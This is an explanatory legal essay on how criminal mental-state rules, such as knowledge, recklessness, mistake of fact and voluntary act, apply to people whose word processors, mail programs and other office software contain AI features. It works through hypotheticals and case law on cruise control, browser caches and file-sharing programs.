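# Criminal intent when AI is built into ordinary software

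## Criminal mental states and AI inside ordinary software

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires. In most prosecutions the government has to prove both this mental state and the prohibited act. Word processors, mail programs and meeting tools now contain artificial intelligence that writes, records and acts for their users, sometimes because a supplier added it in an update. A person can therefore do something the law prohibits without knowing it. How far that ignorance excuses her depends on the mental state the crime requires and on what she did not know.

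In a hypothetical case, an office worker at a charity drafts the yearly report to the state agency that funds its evening classes. She writes that attendance rose over the winter. Before sending the report, she clicks a button that offers to make the text more professional. The new version says attendance rose by 14 percent, though nobody at the charity measured it that closely. She skims the page, recognizes her own points in better prose, and sends it. The agency renews the grant partly because of the number.

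She has given a public body a false figure, and money has been paid as a result. Lawyers generally describe a crime as a wrongful act combined with a culpable mental state at the time of the act, as does *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practitioners. The act is clear here because she deliberately pressed "send". Her state of mind about the 14 percent is harder to establish.

### Four levels of fault

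American lawyers usually sort mental states with the *Model Penal Code* (MPC), a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. It binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, but many states have borrowed from it, and its provisions on mental states have had the most influence, according to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). Pennsylvania's legislators kept the same four levels and changed one word, writing "intentionally" for "purposely" in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*. The levels, from section 2.02(2) of the Code, are these:

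- A person acts purposely when it is her conscious object to do the act or cause the result, and she is aware of the relevant circumstances or believes or hopes that they exist.
- She acts knowingly when she is aware of what she is doing and of the relevant circumstances, and is aware that any result the crime requires is practically certain to follow.
- She acts recklessly when she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a fact exists or that a result will follow.
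- She acts negligently when she should be aware of such a risk and is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not enough for either. Proof of a higher level of culpability always satisfies a lower one.

The Code's other important idea is that a crime has no single mental state. Older common law sorted offenses into those of "general intent" and those of "specific intent", labels that *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), another law review article, calls vague and confusing. The drafters of the Code instead split each offense into its elements, the facts that the prosecution must prove, and attached a mental state to every material one. (An element is not material if it concerns only such things as jurisdiction or time limits.)

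Suppose it is a crime to "knowingly submit a false statement to a public agency". The elements are that the charity worker submitted a statement, that the recipient was a public agency, and that the statement was false. Under section 2.02(4), a mental state that appears once in a statute, with no distinction among the elements, applies to every material element unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. She knew that she was submitting a report and who would get it, but she did not know that the report contained the false figure, so she did not know that her statement was false. Under section 2.04(1), her ignorance is a defense because it rules out the knowledge required for that element, even though she knew everything else and read the report carelessly.

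Suppose the statute omitted "knowingly" and made it a crime to "submit a false statement to a public agency" without specifying a state of mind. Under the default rule in section 2.02(3), the prosecution could succeed by proving purpose, knowledge or recklessness, but not negligence. The dispute would then be about what she understood the button to do. If the same tool had put an invented number into last month's newsletter and she had caught it, a jury could find that she saw the risk this time and went ahead anyway. If she thought the button was a grammar checker, it would be hard to say that she consciously disregarded a risk.

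Legislatures can also require a lower mental state. Under a statute that punishes negligence, she could be convicted if she should have seen the risk. Under one that imposes strict liability as to falsity, the prosecution would not have to prove any mental state about falsity, so her ignorance of the figure would be irrelevant to guilt. The Code's drafters mostly confined strict liability to violations, the minor offenses below the level of a crime, but they recognized that legislatures may make a plain choice to impose it in statutes outside the Code.

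A person can also count as knowing a fact without being certain of it. Under section 2.02(7), being aware of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless she actually believes that it does not. Courts apply a related doctrine, willful blindness, to people who deliberately avoid confirming what they believe is probably true. Neither rule covers the charity worker as described, who suspected nothing.

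### Three kinds of product

The rewriting button is an example of embedded AI, an AI feature inside a product that people use for some other purpose. These features fall roughly into text completion, assistants and agents, and users are likely to miss different things with each.

Text completion software proposes, inserts or rewrites words as a person writes. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) describes predictive text as one of the first consumer uses of AI, often working in the background without users' clear awareness. Autocorrect changes a word, and the writer can compare the result with the word she meant. Current tools work on whole passages. Copilot, Microsoft's AI system for its Office programs, can draft, restructure and rewrite text in Word or suggest a different tone (Datta, *Copilot's agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint*).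 A tool that replaces whole sentences can introduce a new claim along with the new wording, though the claim is still on the screen and the user could have read it.

An assistant does a bounded task around the user's work, such as summarizing an email thread or recording a meeting. Users tend to miss how much information the assistant takes in. In a notice to administrators updated on January 20, 2026, Microsoft reported that Copilot Chat in Outlook was beginning to draw on a user's entire inbox, calendar and meetings on the web, desktop computers and phones. A user who had learned in December what data the feature could access would have had an outdated understanding some weeks later, even without changing a setting.

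An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal the user has set. Agents are the newest of these features in office software. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced in *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* that Copilot could take multi-step actions in documents, worksheets and presentations, and called this the "new default experience". According to Thurrott's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Add New Agentic AI Features*, the features are on by default for consumer subscribers and for businesses that pay for Copilot, and users still control which changes to apply. If the charity worker asks an agent to bring the attendance workbook up to date, she has chosen the goal, but the agent chooses which cells to alter and what to do about a missing month. It may also make a departure, meaning an action she neither asked for nor approved.

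One program can contain more than one of these under a single brand name, and the mix changes. Much of the news about these changes goes to the administrators who run an organization's computers. *What's New in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Patton, 2026) is Microsoft's monthly list of new features for administrators. Microsoft switched on a set of Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents by default for customers who had Copilot and had models from the AI company Anthropic enabled. It told administrators that they didn't need to do anything, and suggested that they inform "helpdesk or content teams". The model behind a feature can also change. According to Microsoft's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Anthropic's models became the default option in Excel and PowerPoint from May 4, 2026, with Word to follow in the summer, unless an administrator decided otherwise.

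Software can also lose AI features. In *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*, Purdue University warned staff and students that from April 15, 2026 people without a paid license would lose Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint but keep it in Outlook. Two colleagues could therefore have the same version of Word on the same day, one with Copilot and one without. A lawyer trying to establish what a user knew would first have to find out what the user's copy of the program contained, which may depend on the date, the license and the administrator's settings.

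Microsoft still announces these features publicly under the Copilot name, and a user who pays attention will usually notice that something has been added. A default setting shows only that she could have the feature without choosing it.

### How many people recognize the AI they use

The best-known figures come from Gallup (2025), which surveyed 3,975 US adults between November 26 and December 4, 2024 with Telescope, an organization that invests in technology. Only 36 percent said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, but when Gallup asked separately about six common kinds of product, 99 percent had used at least one. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it.

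That conclusion depends on what counts as AI. Jones (2025) reports in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* that the products included Siri, Google Maps, Instagram, Netflix and eBay. Most people recognized voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as AI, and fewer recognized weather apps, maps and streaming services. But someone who answers "no" may know that Netflix predicts what she will like and not call that AI. A court asking what she knew would care much more about whether she understood what the program does than about whether she called it AI.

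Talker Research found a similar gap in a survey of 2,000 Americans in late 2025. Fifty-one percent did not think they used AI on their phones, but 86 percent reported using common AI tools daily once they saw a list. The list had the same weakness, because it included weather alerts and automatic screen brightness. Samsung, which sells phones with AI features, paid for the survey.

Newer polling is more careful and gives smaller numbers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, and asked about one specific feature, the AI summaries at the top of search results. Sixty percent said they read them, 30 percent said they did not, and 10 percent were not sure. That last figure, far below two-thirds, is a fairly direct measure of how many people cannot tell whether they use a particular AI feature. However, search engines display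 these summaries prominently, and a feature behind a button in a word processor may be easier to overlook.

*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96 percent of respondents in the same survey had heard at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot was 48 percent, up from 26 percent in 2022, so Gallup's figure may already be out of date. When asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, more than named any other technology. This could help explain why people miss embedded AI, if they picture something they open and talk to, but Pew did not test that.

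In a Gallup report that HR Dive covered in December 2025, 37 percent of US workers said their employer had implemented AI to improve productivity, efficiency and quality, 40 percent said it had not, and 23 percent did not know. Workers in the last group might still recognize an AI feature when they saw one, but they could not have told a prosecutor whether their office used AI.

The largest study, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It distinguished intentional use of AI from passive use, such as relying on an email filter. About 48 percent scored low on four questions about their own knowledge of AI, including whether they understood when it is being used. Yet 60 percent thought they could use AI effectively, and 55 percent thought they could judge the accuracy of its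 answers. Since 48 and 55 percent add up to more than 100, some people who felt they knew little about AI also trusted themselves to judge its accuracy.

Kraishan's own evidence, from 1.48 million app reviews, is weaker. Of the apps, 47.4 percent had AI features, and only 11.9 percent of the reviews mentioned AI, but reviewers have no particular reason to mention everything they notice.

Together, the surveys make it believable that an ordinary user did not know a given program contained AI. Showing that a particular defendant did not know requires evidence about her, such as her training, her messages and what her screen displayed.

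### Not knowing about the AI, and not knowing what it did

All of these polls asked whether people know that AI is there. The charity worker's defense to the "knowingly" charge was that she did not know about the 14 percent, and a person can know either fact without knowing the other.

Suppose she knows that the button runs an AI model and has used it for a year, but doesn't notice the false number. She has a defense to any charge that requires her to know the statement was false. Now suppose she believes the button is a style checker with no AI in it. She reads the new sentence, sees the 14 percent, knows that nobody measured it, and sends the report because the figure will help. She has knowingly submitted a false statement, and her mistake about the software does not affect any element of the offense.

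For most crimes, not knowing what the software did can be a complete answer to the charge, while not knowing that it was AI matters only indirectly. It affects whether she saw, or should have seen, a risk of invented figures, so it matters most where recklessness or negligence is enough. But if a statute makes the use of AI an element of the crime, not knowing about the AI may itself be a defense. None of these surveys gives a figure for how often people notice what a tool has changed in a document before they send it under their own name.

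## Which facts the user must know

A user of embedded AI can be ignorant of four things. She may not know that the program contains AI. She may know that it does, but not that the AI was working on a particular document. She may not know what the AI wrote, changed or did. Or she may know all of that but not that the result is against the law. Which kind of ignorance can defeat a charge depends on how the statute defines the crime.

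### Why the presence of AI rarely matters

Section 2.02(1) of the *Model Penal Code* requires a guilty state of mind only about the material elements of an offense, and no element of submitting a false statement to a public agency concerns the tool. The charity worker could have typed the 14 percent herself, copied it from a colleague or got it from a rewriting button, and the elements would be the same. The prosecution does not have to prove that she knew the button ran an AI model, and she gains no defense by showing that she did not. The same goes for whether the feature was switched on. (A few statutes do make the use of AI an element, and there the answer changes.)

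Falsity is an element, and in her case the software supplied it. That is why it matters whether she knew what the software wrote.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned in much the same way about threats in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Elonis v. United States* (2015). Anthony Elonis had posted violent lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife, the police and a school shooting. The federal statute prohibits transmitting a threat to injure someone but does not specify a mental state. The trial judge let the jury convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as serious threats, and it convicted him on four of five counts. The Supreme Court reversed. Elonis knew he was sending messages, but sending a message is not wrong in itself. The crucial element was that the message was threatening, so the prosecution had to prove a guilty state of mind about that element.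 The Court left open whether recklessness would be enough. Sending a report is not wrong in itself either, and the element that makes the charity worker's conduct wrong is that the report was false.

Even the government accepted in *Elonis* that someone who mails a sealed envelope without knowing its contents lacks the necessary mental state. Justice Thomas, who dissented and wanted a less demanding standard, said the same of a mailman who delivers a threatening letter. A user who sends a report without reading a sentence that software added to it is in much the same position. Unlike the mailman, she could have read it, which may help show that she was reckless or deliberately avoided the truth, but does not by itself show that she knew what it said.

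Like the MPC, federal law makes an exception to the knowledge requirement for jurisdictional elements, such as an effect on interstate commerce. These elements normally have nothing to do with whether the conduct is wrongful, as Justice Breyer explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). A user who did not know that her message left the state could not use that as a defense.

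### What she knew about the tool, as evidence

A user's knowledge of the AI is still evidence of what she knew about its output. *Health Care Claims Fraud* (New Jersey Courts, 2002), a model jury instruction, tells jurors that knowledge cannot be seen and must be inferred from what the defendant said and did and from the surrounding circumstances. Her beliefs about the software are among those circumstances.

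This evidence can help either side. If the charity worker had complained to a colleague that the tool makes up statistics, the jury may think she probably read the new version closely and saw the number. If she thought the tool only fixed commas, the jury may more easily believe that she skimmed a page she thought was her own writing.

She may also have seen the number and thought it was true. Suppose she knows the tool is AI and believes it can read the charity's attendance workbook, so she assumes it calculated the "14 percent." She knows the figure is in the report but does not know it is false, and her belief about the AI makes her account more plausible. A worker who thought the button was a grammar checker would find it harder to explain why she trusted a statistic it had added.

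### How a mistake of fact defeats a charge

Lawyers call a false belief of this kind a mistake of fact. Under section 2.04(1) of the MPC, such a mistake, like the charity worker's ignorance, is a defense if it rules out the mental state that an element requires. The word "defense" is slightly misleading, because the defendant is denying that the prosecution has proved a crime rather than excusing one. Justice O'Hern made this point in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton* (1999), and quoted the drafters' comment that the law would be the same without the provision.

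Most states require the prosecution to disprove the mistake beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the same opinion. Under Maine's statute *Ignorance or mistake*, evidence of a mistake "may raise a reasonable doubt" about the mental state. So the charity worker does not have to prove that she missed the figure. If the program's log shows that she sent the report ten seconds after clicking the button, that may be enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

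The mental state an offense requires determines which mistakes defeat the charge. O'Hern borrowed an example from Hawaii, in which a person takes someone else's umbrella from a rack, thinking it is his own. If theft requires intention or knowledge, any honest mistake defeats the charge, even a reckless one. If recklessness is enough, a careless mistake still defeats it but a reckless one does not. If negligence is enough, a careless mistake does not defeat it either.

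The MPC treats ignorance and mistake alike, which matters for embedded AI because many users have never thought about what a feature did. Australian federal law is less forgiving for strict liability offenses. It excuses a reasonable mistake but not ignorance, and a person can be mistaken about facts only after considering whether they existed, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Mistake of fact (strict liability)*. Someone who never wondered whether a tool had altered her report would have no defense under that rule, but a colleague who checked the settings and reasonably concluded that it could not alter anything might have one.

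### The same false figure under two offenses

In New Jersey, the same false statement in a health care claim can be either of two offenses, depending on the person's mental state. Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Health care claims fraud, degree of crime; prosecution guidelines* (2023), someone who is not a health practitioner commits a third-degree crime by making a fraudulent claim knowingly, and a less serious fourth-degree crime by doing so recklessly. The fraud consists of making a false or misleading statement of material fact in a document that seeks payment for health care. Under the model instruction, a fact is material if it could have affected the decision to pay.

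Suppose two billing clerks at a New Jersey clinic, Ruth and Dana, each draft a claim for a patient who came to nine physical therapy sessions. Each writes that the patient attended "several" sessions, clicks a button that polishes the text, and gets back a claim for 14 sessions.

Ruth thinks the button corrects grammar and has never heard that the program contains AI. She notices the 14, knows the patient came nine times, and supposes she must have mistyped, but she sends the claim anyway because the clinic could use the money. She is guilty of the knowing offense because she submitted a claim with a number that she knew was false and that could have changed what the insurer paid. Her mistake about the software makes no difference, as in the charity worker's case.

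Dana has used the AI for a year and could explain to a colleague how it works. She skims the claim and misses the 14. She is not guilty of the knowing offense, because she did not know the claim contained a false statement.

Under the model instruction, jurors who are not convinced that Dana acted knowingly must consider the reckless offense. As with the charity worker, her experience with the tool could count against her if it had invented figures before. A year without an error would make a conviction much harder.

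Some legislatures cover both knowledge and recklessness in one offense. Section 501 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Auditors under fire*, applies to anyone who "knowingly or recklessly" makes a materially misleading statement to a company's auditor. If Dana worked in an accounts office and sent a false figure to the auditor, the prosecution would have to show that she was reckless, but not that she had noticed the false figure.

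### Does the mistake have to be reasonable?

One objection is that Dana should have read the claim, and that the law should not reward her for failing to. Some American jurisdictions do limit the defense to reasonable mistakes. LawShelf's *Mistake of fact*, part of an online law course, describes this as the typical requirement, which some jurisdictions drop for crimes of specific intent. Under the Model Penal Code, reasonableness is not a separate condition for any crime. The mistake only has to rule out the mental state that the offense requires.

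I think the best argument for the MPC's position comes from a California theft case that O'Hern discussed in *Sexton*.

 

In *People v. Navarro* (1979), a man took wooden beams from a construction site and said he thought the owner had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury that this belief would excuse him only if it was reasonable. The reviewing court held that the instruction was wrong, because a man who honestly believes he may take the beams does not intend to steal them, even if his belief is unreasonable. Under the judge's instruction, he could be guilty of theft for carelessness alone. A similar rule could convict Dana of a knowing offense for skimming a page.

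New Jersey's statute, *Ignorance or mistake* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2024), could mislead a reader because it still limits the defense to a defendant who "reasonably arrived at" the mistaken conclusion. The model instruction, *Ignorance or Mistake* (New Jersey Courts, 2007), omits those words and explains that *Sexton* eliminated the reasonableness requirement, since even an unreasonable mistake can rule out the required state of mind.

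For a reckless offense, it is not enough to ask whether a mistake was reasonable, because an unreasonable mistake can be either careless or reckless. Ronald Sexton was fifteen when he shot a friend with a gun that, by his account, the friend had told him was empty. He had never owned or fired a gun, and he did not check it. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a merely careless belief that the gun was unloaded could defeat a charge of reckless manslaughter, but a reckless belief could not. Under the reckless offense, the same distinction would apply to Dana's belief that her claim was accurate.

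### A user who thought she was committing a different crime

Under section 2.04(2) of the MPC, a defendant's mistake does not lead to an acquittal if she would have been guilty of another offense had the facts been as she supposed. It does reduce the grade and degree of the offense to those of the crime she thought she was committing.

The law may not require a mistake to be reasonable, but jurors still have to believe that the defendant made it. In FindLaw's *State of New Jersey v. Jose Pena*, police at Newark Airport found about fifteen kilograms of cocaine in Pena's suitcase. He testified that he thought he was carrying six stolen fur coats for a fee of $2,000. The jury convicted him of the drug offenses, and the judge sentenced him to twenty years. In 2004 the state's highest court ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jurors that if they believed Pena, they could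 convict him of receiving stolen property instead. A dissenting opinion called the error harmless, partly because six long fur coats would not have fitted in the suitcase.

Courts and scholars disagree about which crime a defendant should be convicted of when he thought he was committing a less serious one. In New Jersey, he is convicted of the offense he thought he was committing. Under the commentary to Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Ignorance or mistake; reduction in grade and class of the offense*, he is convicted of the more serious offense, but his sentence is capped at the level of the lesser one.

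Suppose that knowingly submitting a false expense claim is a misdemeanor, and that doing so for more than $5,000 is a felony. An employee adds $80 for a taxi she never took. An AI feature reformats the sheet and turns the $80 into $8,000, and she submits it without noticing. She did not know that the claim exceeded $5,000, so she lacks the knowledge that the felony requires. But she would have been guilty of the misdemeanor if the facts had been as she supposed, so she faces punishment at that level. Section 2.04(2) would not apply if she had merely thought she was breaking an office rule against using AI, because the supposed wrong has to be an offense.

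### Not knowing that it was illegal

If Ruth knows that the 14 is false, she is guilty even if she thinks that rounding up a claim is ordinary practice and not a crime. Under section 2.02(9) of the MPC, the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant knew, or should have known, that her conduct was an offense, unless the law defining the offense requires it. Justice Thomas gave an example in *McFadden v. United States*, a 2015 drug case quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A man who knows he is distributing heroin, but does not know that heroin is on the government's list of controlled substances, is guilty of knowingly distributing a controlled substance.

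Chief Justice Roberts was less sure about that example. In a separate opinion, reprinted in Case Clips (2015), he pointed out that not knowing about a legal element of an offense can be a defense. England (2024), in *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law*, writes that such conflicts have become more common as criminal law has grown more complex.

Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, lost his university place because of poor grades, and later fired two guns at a shooting range. A statute prohibits people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing firearms. In *Rehaif*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew he was in the country unlawfully, although that is a legal question. His immigration status was a "collateral" legal matter, separate from whether the gun law existed. The Court had taken a similar approach to a statute against using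 food stamps in unauthorized ways.

The same reasoning could apply to office software. If a statute punished anyone who knowingly filed a report that the grant rules did not authorize, a worker could have a defense if she misread the rules or did not know that her software had filed the report.

The MPC also excuses a mistaken belief that conduct is legal, but only if the government had not published the law or otherwise made it reasonably available, or if the defendant reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong, such as a statute, a court decision or an interpretation by the responsible public official. The defendant must prove this defense by a preponderance of the evidence. Neither a software company's help page nor a chatbot's answer to a legal question is an official statement. New Jersey also excuses someone who diligently pursues all available means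 of finding out what the law is and honestly concludes, as a law-abiding and prudent person would, that the conduct is legal, a standard that asking a chatbot once would hardly meet.

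## When software acts without its user: cruise control, cached files and default sharing

The charity worker, Ruth and Dana all sent their documents themselves, and the dispute was about what they knew at the time. A user can also argue that the software acted and she did nothing. American courts heard versions of that argument from drivers using cruise control and from people whose computers had saved or shared files automatically, long before word processors could generate text.

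### The requirement of a voluntary act

Section 2.01(1) of the *Model Penal Code* requires criminal liability to rest on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. The Code defines an act as a bodily movement. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis are not voluntary, nor is any other movement that does not come from the person's own effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

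The rule gives a software user little defense. Her conduct only has to include a voluntary act, so the prosecution does not have to show that she performed every step. A movement made out of habit counts. The charity worker who clicks the rewriting button out of habit and then presses "send" has acted voluntarily twice, although she never typed the 14 percent. She would have a better argument if the program had sent the report by itself while she was at lunch. The prosecution would then have to point to something she did earlier, such as switching the feature on, or to her failure to stop it. Under section 2.01(3), a failure to act is enough only if the law defining the offense says so or another law imposes a duty to act.

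Possession fits this scheme awkwardly because having a thing involves no movement. Section 2.01(4) treats possession as an act if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of her control over it for long enough to have been able to give it up. New York Penal Law's *Culpability; definitions of terms* contains a very similar rule. The treatise chapter *Chapter 9 Actus Reus* compares keeping a thing after discovering it to an omission, because the possessor fails in a duty to get rid of it.

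Suppose a statute prohibits possessing other people's medical records, and an AI feature in the charity worker's mail program saves one to her project folder from a message she never opened. Under the Code, she does not possess the record while she is unaware of it. Later she opens the folder and recognizes the record. If she deletes it, she has probably committed no offense, but if she leaves it there for a month, she possesses it, even though the software put it there.

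### Drivers who blamed the cruise control

In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey Superior Court case, radar had clocked Milton Packin at 69 miles per hour in a 50-mile zone. He testified that after having his cruise control repaired, he set it at 50 and did not look at the speedometer again. The car "took off", he said, and he had stopped or was stopping by the time a state trooper flagged him down. He argued that the device was driving, not him, and that setting it at 50 showed he meant to obey the limit.

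The court rejected both arguments. Judge Labrecque wrote that a motorist who entrusts his car to an automatic device is still driving it, and that public safety would suffer if drivers could escape the traffic laws by handing a task to a machine. Packin's intent was irrelevant because the offense did not require it. Packin relied on a Minnesota case in which a driver went through a flashing signal after his brakes failed without warning, but that driver had no chance to correct the fault, while Packin "had but to touch the brake". New Jersey has since adopted the Code's definition of a voluntary act in its criminal statutes, in New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Requirement of voluntary act; omission as basis of liability* (2017). That definition would hardly have helped Packin, since he was at the wheel and had set the device himself.

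In *State v. Baker* (Kansas Court of Appeals, 1977), Keith Baker was charged with driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. He offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he had hit the off button, hit the coast button and tapped the brakes without immediate success. Baker conceded that speeding was a strict liability offense in Kansas, so he did not argue about his state of mind. He argued that even a strict liability offense requires a voluntary act and that his speeding was not one. The trial judge excluded the evidence, found him guilty and fined him $10 plus costs.

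The appeal judges agreed that a driver would have a defense if his speeding resulted from something unforeseen that he had not caused and could not prevent. But they distinguished brakes and throttles, which are essential to a car, from a cruise control, to which the driver has "voluntarily delegated partial control". Because Baker had switched it on, he caused the speeding. His evidence might have helped to explain or mitigate the offense, but it was not a defense.

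The New Jersey court's point about touching the brake does not fit Baker's case well, since he said he had tried that. The Kansas judges noted that he apparently managed to stop when the police told him to, but they based their decision mostly on his choice to use the device. Courts elsewhere had disagreed about whether drivers are guilty even when an essential part of the car fails. Among the cases the Kansas judges reviewed, the Ohio Supreme Court had convicted a bus driver who missed a stop sign because his brakes failed, while a Connecticut court had overturned the speeding conviction of a man whose throttle spring broke.

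Users of embedded AI often have not made the kind of choice that counted against Baker. Baker switched on the cruise control, and the charity worker clicked the button. But a colleague whose administrator enabled a feature overnight has delegated nothing, and on the Kansas reasoning she looks more like the driver with the broken throttle. The distinction would help her mainly against a strict liability charge, where her only argument may be that she did not act. It might not help even there, because section 2.05(1) of the Code generally drops the voluntary act requirement, along with the mental state requirement, for violations, which would probably include ordinary speeding.

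The drivers lost because the law did not care what they knew. If New Jersey had punished only knowing speeding, and the judge had believed Packin, he would have won without any debate about who was driving, because he thought he was going 50. (Drivers who rely on automated steering can face charges of recklessness or negligence, to which these two cases give no answer.)

### Files that a browser saves by itself

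Possession usually does require knowledge, and the cases about web browsers were decided differently. A browser automatically saves copies of the pages its user visits in a part of the disk called the cache, so that they load faster next time. When a person has looked at illegal images of children, copies may stay there, and prosecutors have charged people with possessing those copies.

The FBI found between 15,120 and 19,000 such images on John Kuchinski's computer. He accepted responsibility for the 110 in his downloads and recycle bin. The rest were in the cache, and in *United States of America v. John Charles Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether they counted toward his sentence. The federal sentencing guidelines give each offense a numerical level and raise it for facts that call for a heavier sentence. The 110 images added two levels,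 but more than 600 would have added five.

The court held that the cached images did not count. According to the evidence, the browser saved pages automatically, and most users, sophisticated or not, did not know the files were on their computers. Nobody had shown that Kuchinski was a skilled user, that he had tried to open the cache or that he knew it existed. Judge Fernandez wrote that holding him responsible for its contents "turns abysmal ignorance into knowledge". The court affirmed his conviction but sent the case back for resentencing.

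Judge Fernandez contrasted Kuchinski with two defendants who had lost. Romm knew about his cache and had gone into it to delete files. Tucker may have wished his browser did not save what he viewed, but he conceded that he knew it did. A crime of knowledge depends on whether the user knew what her software did by default, so disliking it is no defense.

*Kuchinski* concerned only the length of a sentence, but other courts have overturned convictions. The Tenth Circuit (2011) ordered a trial court in Oklahoma to vacate both the conviction and the sentence in another case involving cached images. In *People v Kent* (2012), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reached a similar result for some of the charges. James Kent, a college professor, complained that his office computer was malfunctioning, and a student employee who scanned it for viruses found suspicious pictures.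 A police examiner later recovered an illegal web page from the browser's cache. He also recovered a video and more than 130 images that someone had downloaded and then deleted.

The judges reversed the convictions that rested on the cached page because the prosecution had not shown that Kent knew about the cache, and nobody can knowingly possess something he does not know exists. They upheld the convictions for the video and 132 images because saving those took a deliberate step, and his browsing, careful filing and messages showed that he took it knowingly. Prosecutors could still use the cached page as evidence of what he had looked at, and to help show that he had not reached such pages by accident. A prosecutor could use a log kept by an AI feature in the same way, even if the user did not know the log existed.

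The majority also held that viewing an image on a screen is not possession without some further act, such as printing, saving or downloading it. Judge Graffeo, who agreed only with the result, objected that this made it legal in New York to view such images knowingly. The legislature acted within four months. In *Governor Cuomo Signs Bill Strengthening Laws Against Internet Access of Child Pornography* (Golden, 2012), a state senator announced a new law to close the "loophole". The current statute, New York Penal Law's *Possessing a sexual performance by a child*, also covers a person who "knowingly accesses with intent to view" the material. Congress had made a similar change to federal law in 2008.

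Both legislatures kept the requirement of knowledge. The crime had depended on what the browser did after the user opened the page, and they extended it to cover opening the page itself. Legislators worried about embedded AI could likewise prohibit a step that the user takes deliberately.

When an English court considered hidden cache files in 2000, it held that possessing an image required some knowledge that the image existed. It could instead have said that a person who knows he has a computer possesses whatever is on it, which is how English judges have reasoned about guns. In *Regina v Steele* (1993), a man was guilty of possessing a firearm without a certificate because he knew he had a holdall with something in it, although he did not know what.

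### Programs that share by default

Defendants who used file-sharing programs had a harder time, because those programs are designed for sharing. LimeWire and its competitors let people download files directly from one another's computers. The programs typically put a user's downloads in a shared folder, where other people could copy them unless the user changed the settings. A man who used LimeWire only to collect illegal images could find that he had also distributed them, which raised his sentence.

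In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. William Ralph Dodd* (2010), an investigator had searched the file-sharing network LimeWire and found illegal files on offer from Dodd's computer. Dodd pleaded guilty to receiving and possessing such files but denied that he had meant to make them available. The sentencing guidelines added two offense levels if the offense involved distribution, and neither side presented evidence at the sentencing hearing about what he knew. The appeals court upheld the increase. Judge Loken wrote that because the purpose of a file-sharing program is to share, a judge may infer that the defendant knew he was sharing unless there is "concrete evidence of ignorance". He quoted another court's comparison of a file-sharing user to the owner of a self-service gas station, who may be absent but has put up a sign inviting drivers to fill their cars.

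The comparison assumes that the defendant put up the sign. Five months later, in *United States of America v. Michael Shane Durham* (2010), a different panel of the same court, the Eighth Circuit, considered a man who may not have done so. Durham's brother Casey testified that he and Durham's daughter had installed LimeWire on the family computer so that she could download music. Casey left the default settings in place and never told Durham that other people could take files from the computer. He said Durham "wasn't real sure how to use it". The trial judge had reasoned that anyone who knew how to download from strangers must have understood that it was a "two-way street".

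The appeals court reversed the increase by two votes to one. Durham admitted he knew he was downloading files, but the majority saw no evidence that he knew he was uploading them. They treated Casey's testimony as the concrete evidence of ignorance that *Dodd* called for. They also held that using a file-sharing program does not automatically trigger the increase.

Judge Gruender, dissenting, cited a detective's testimony that arrows on the LimeWire screen showed files going out as well as coming in, and that anyone who had used the program for months would see this. He thought it "barely possible" for a user to share files without knowing it, and only for someone with very little experience. Durham's desktop also had a shortcut to a folder with "shared" in its name. Gruender argued that, even if the evidence allowed two views, an appeals court should have left the choice to the trial judge.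 The majority replied that the shortcut showed only that Durham wanted quick access to his downloads.

Gruender's points about deference and the arrows are both strong. But the arrows count only if Durham understood them, and the best evidence on that was the testimony of a brother who had reason to help him. Plainer warnings would make it easier to infer that a user knew he was sharing files. An article by the prosecutors' association NDAA describes a case in which the Fifth Circuit held that a LimeWire user was aware of the sharing because the installer had warned him at least twice. Such warnings would not show what a user knew if his brother had clicked through the installation.

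By then federal courts disagreed about whether the increase required any mental state. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, three circuits applied it to anyone who used a file-sharing program, even negligently. Three others required proof that the defendant knew the program shared files, although one would accept reckless disregard. The Sixth Circuit presumed that users knew this, and the Eighth applied the *Dodd* inference. The Commission noted that some programs shared files only if the user opted in, while others shared them unless the user opted out. From November 1, 2016, it limited the two-level increase to a defendant who "knowingly engaged in distribution".

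The amendment settled which mental state the increase requires but did not specify how to prove it. In *United States of America v. Justin Stephen Martinez* (2020), the defendant said he had carefully deleted files from his shared folder because he knew that other people could take them. Investigators had still downloaded about 1,000 files. The Eighth Circuit, in an opinion by Colloton, upheld the increase because the defendant's explanation proved that he knew how the program worked.

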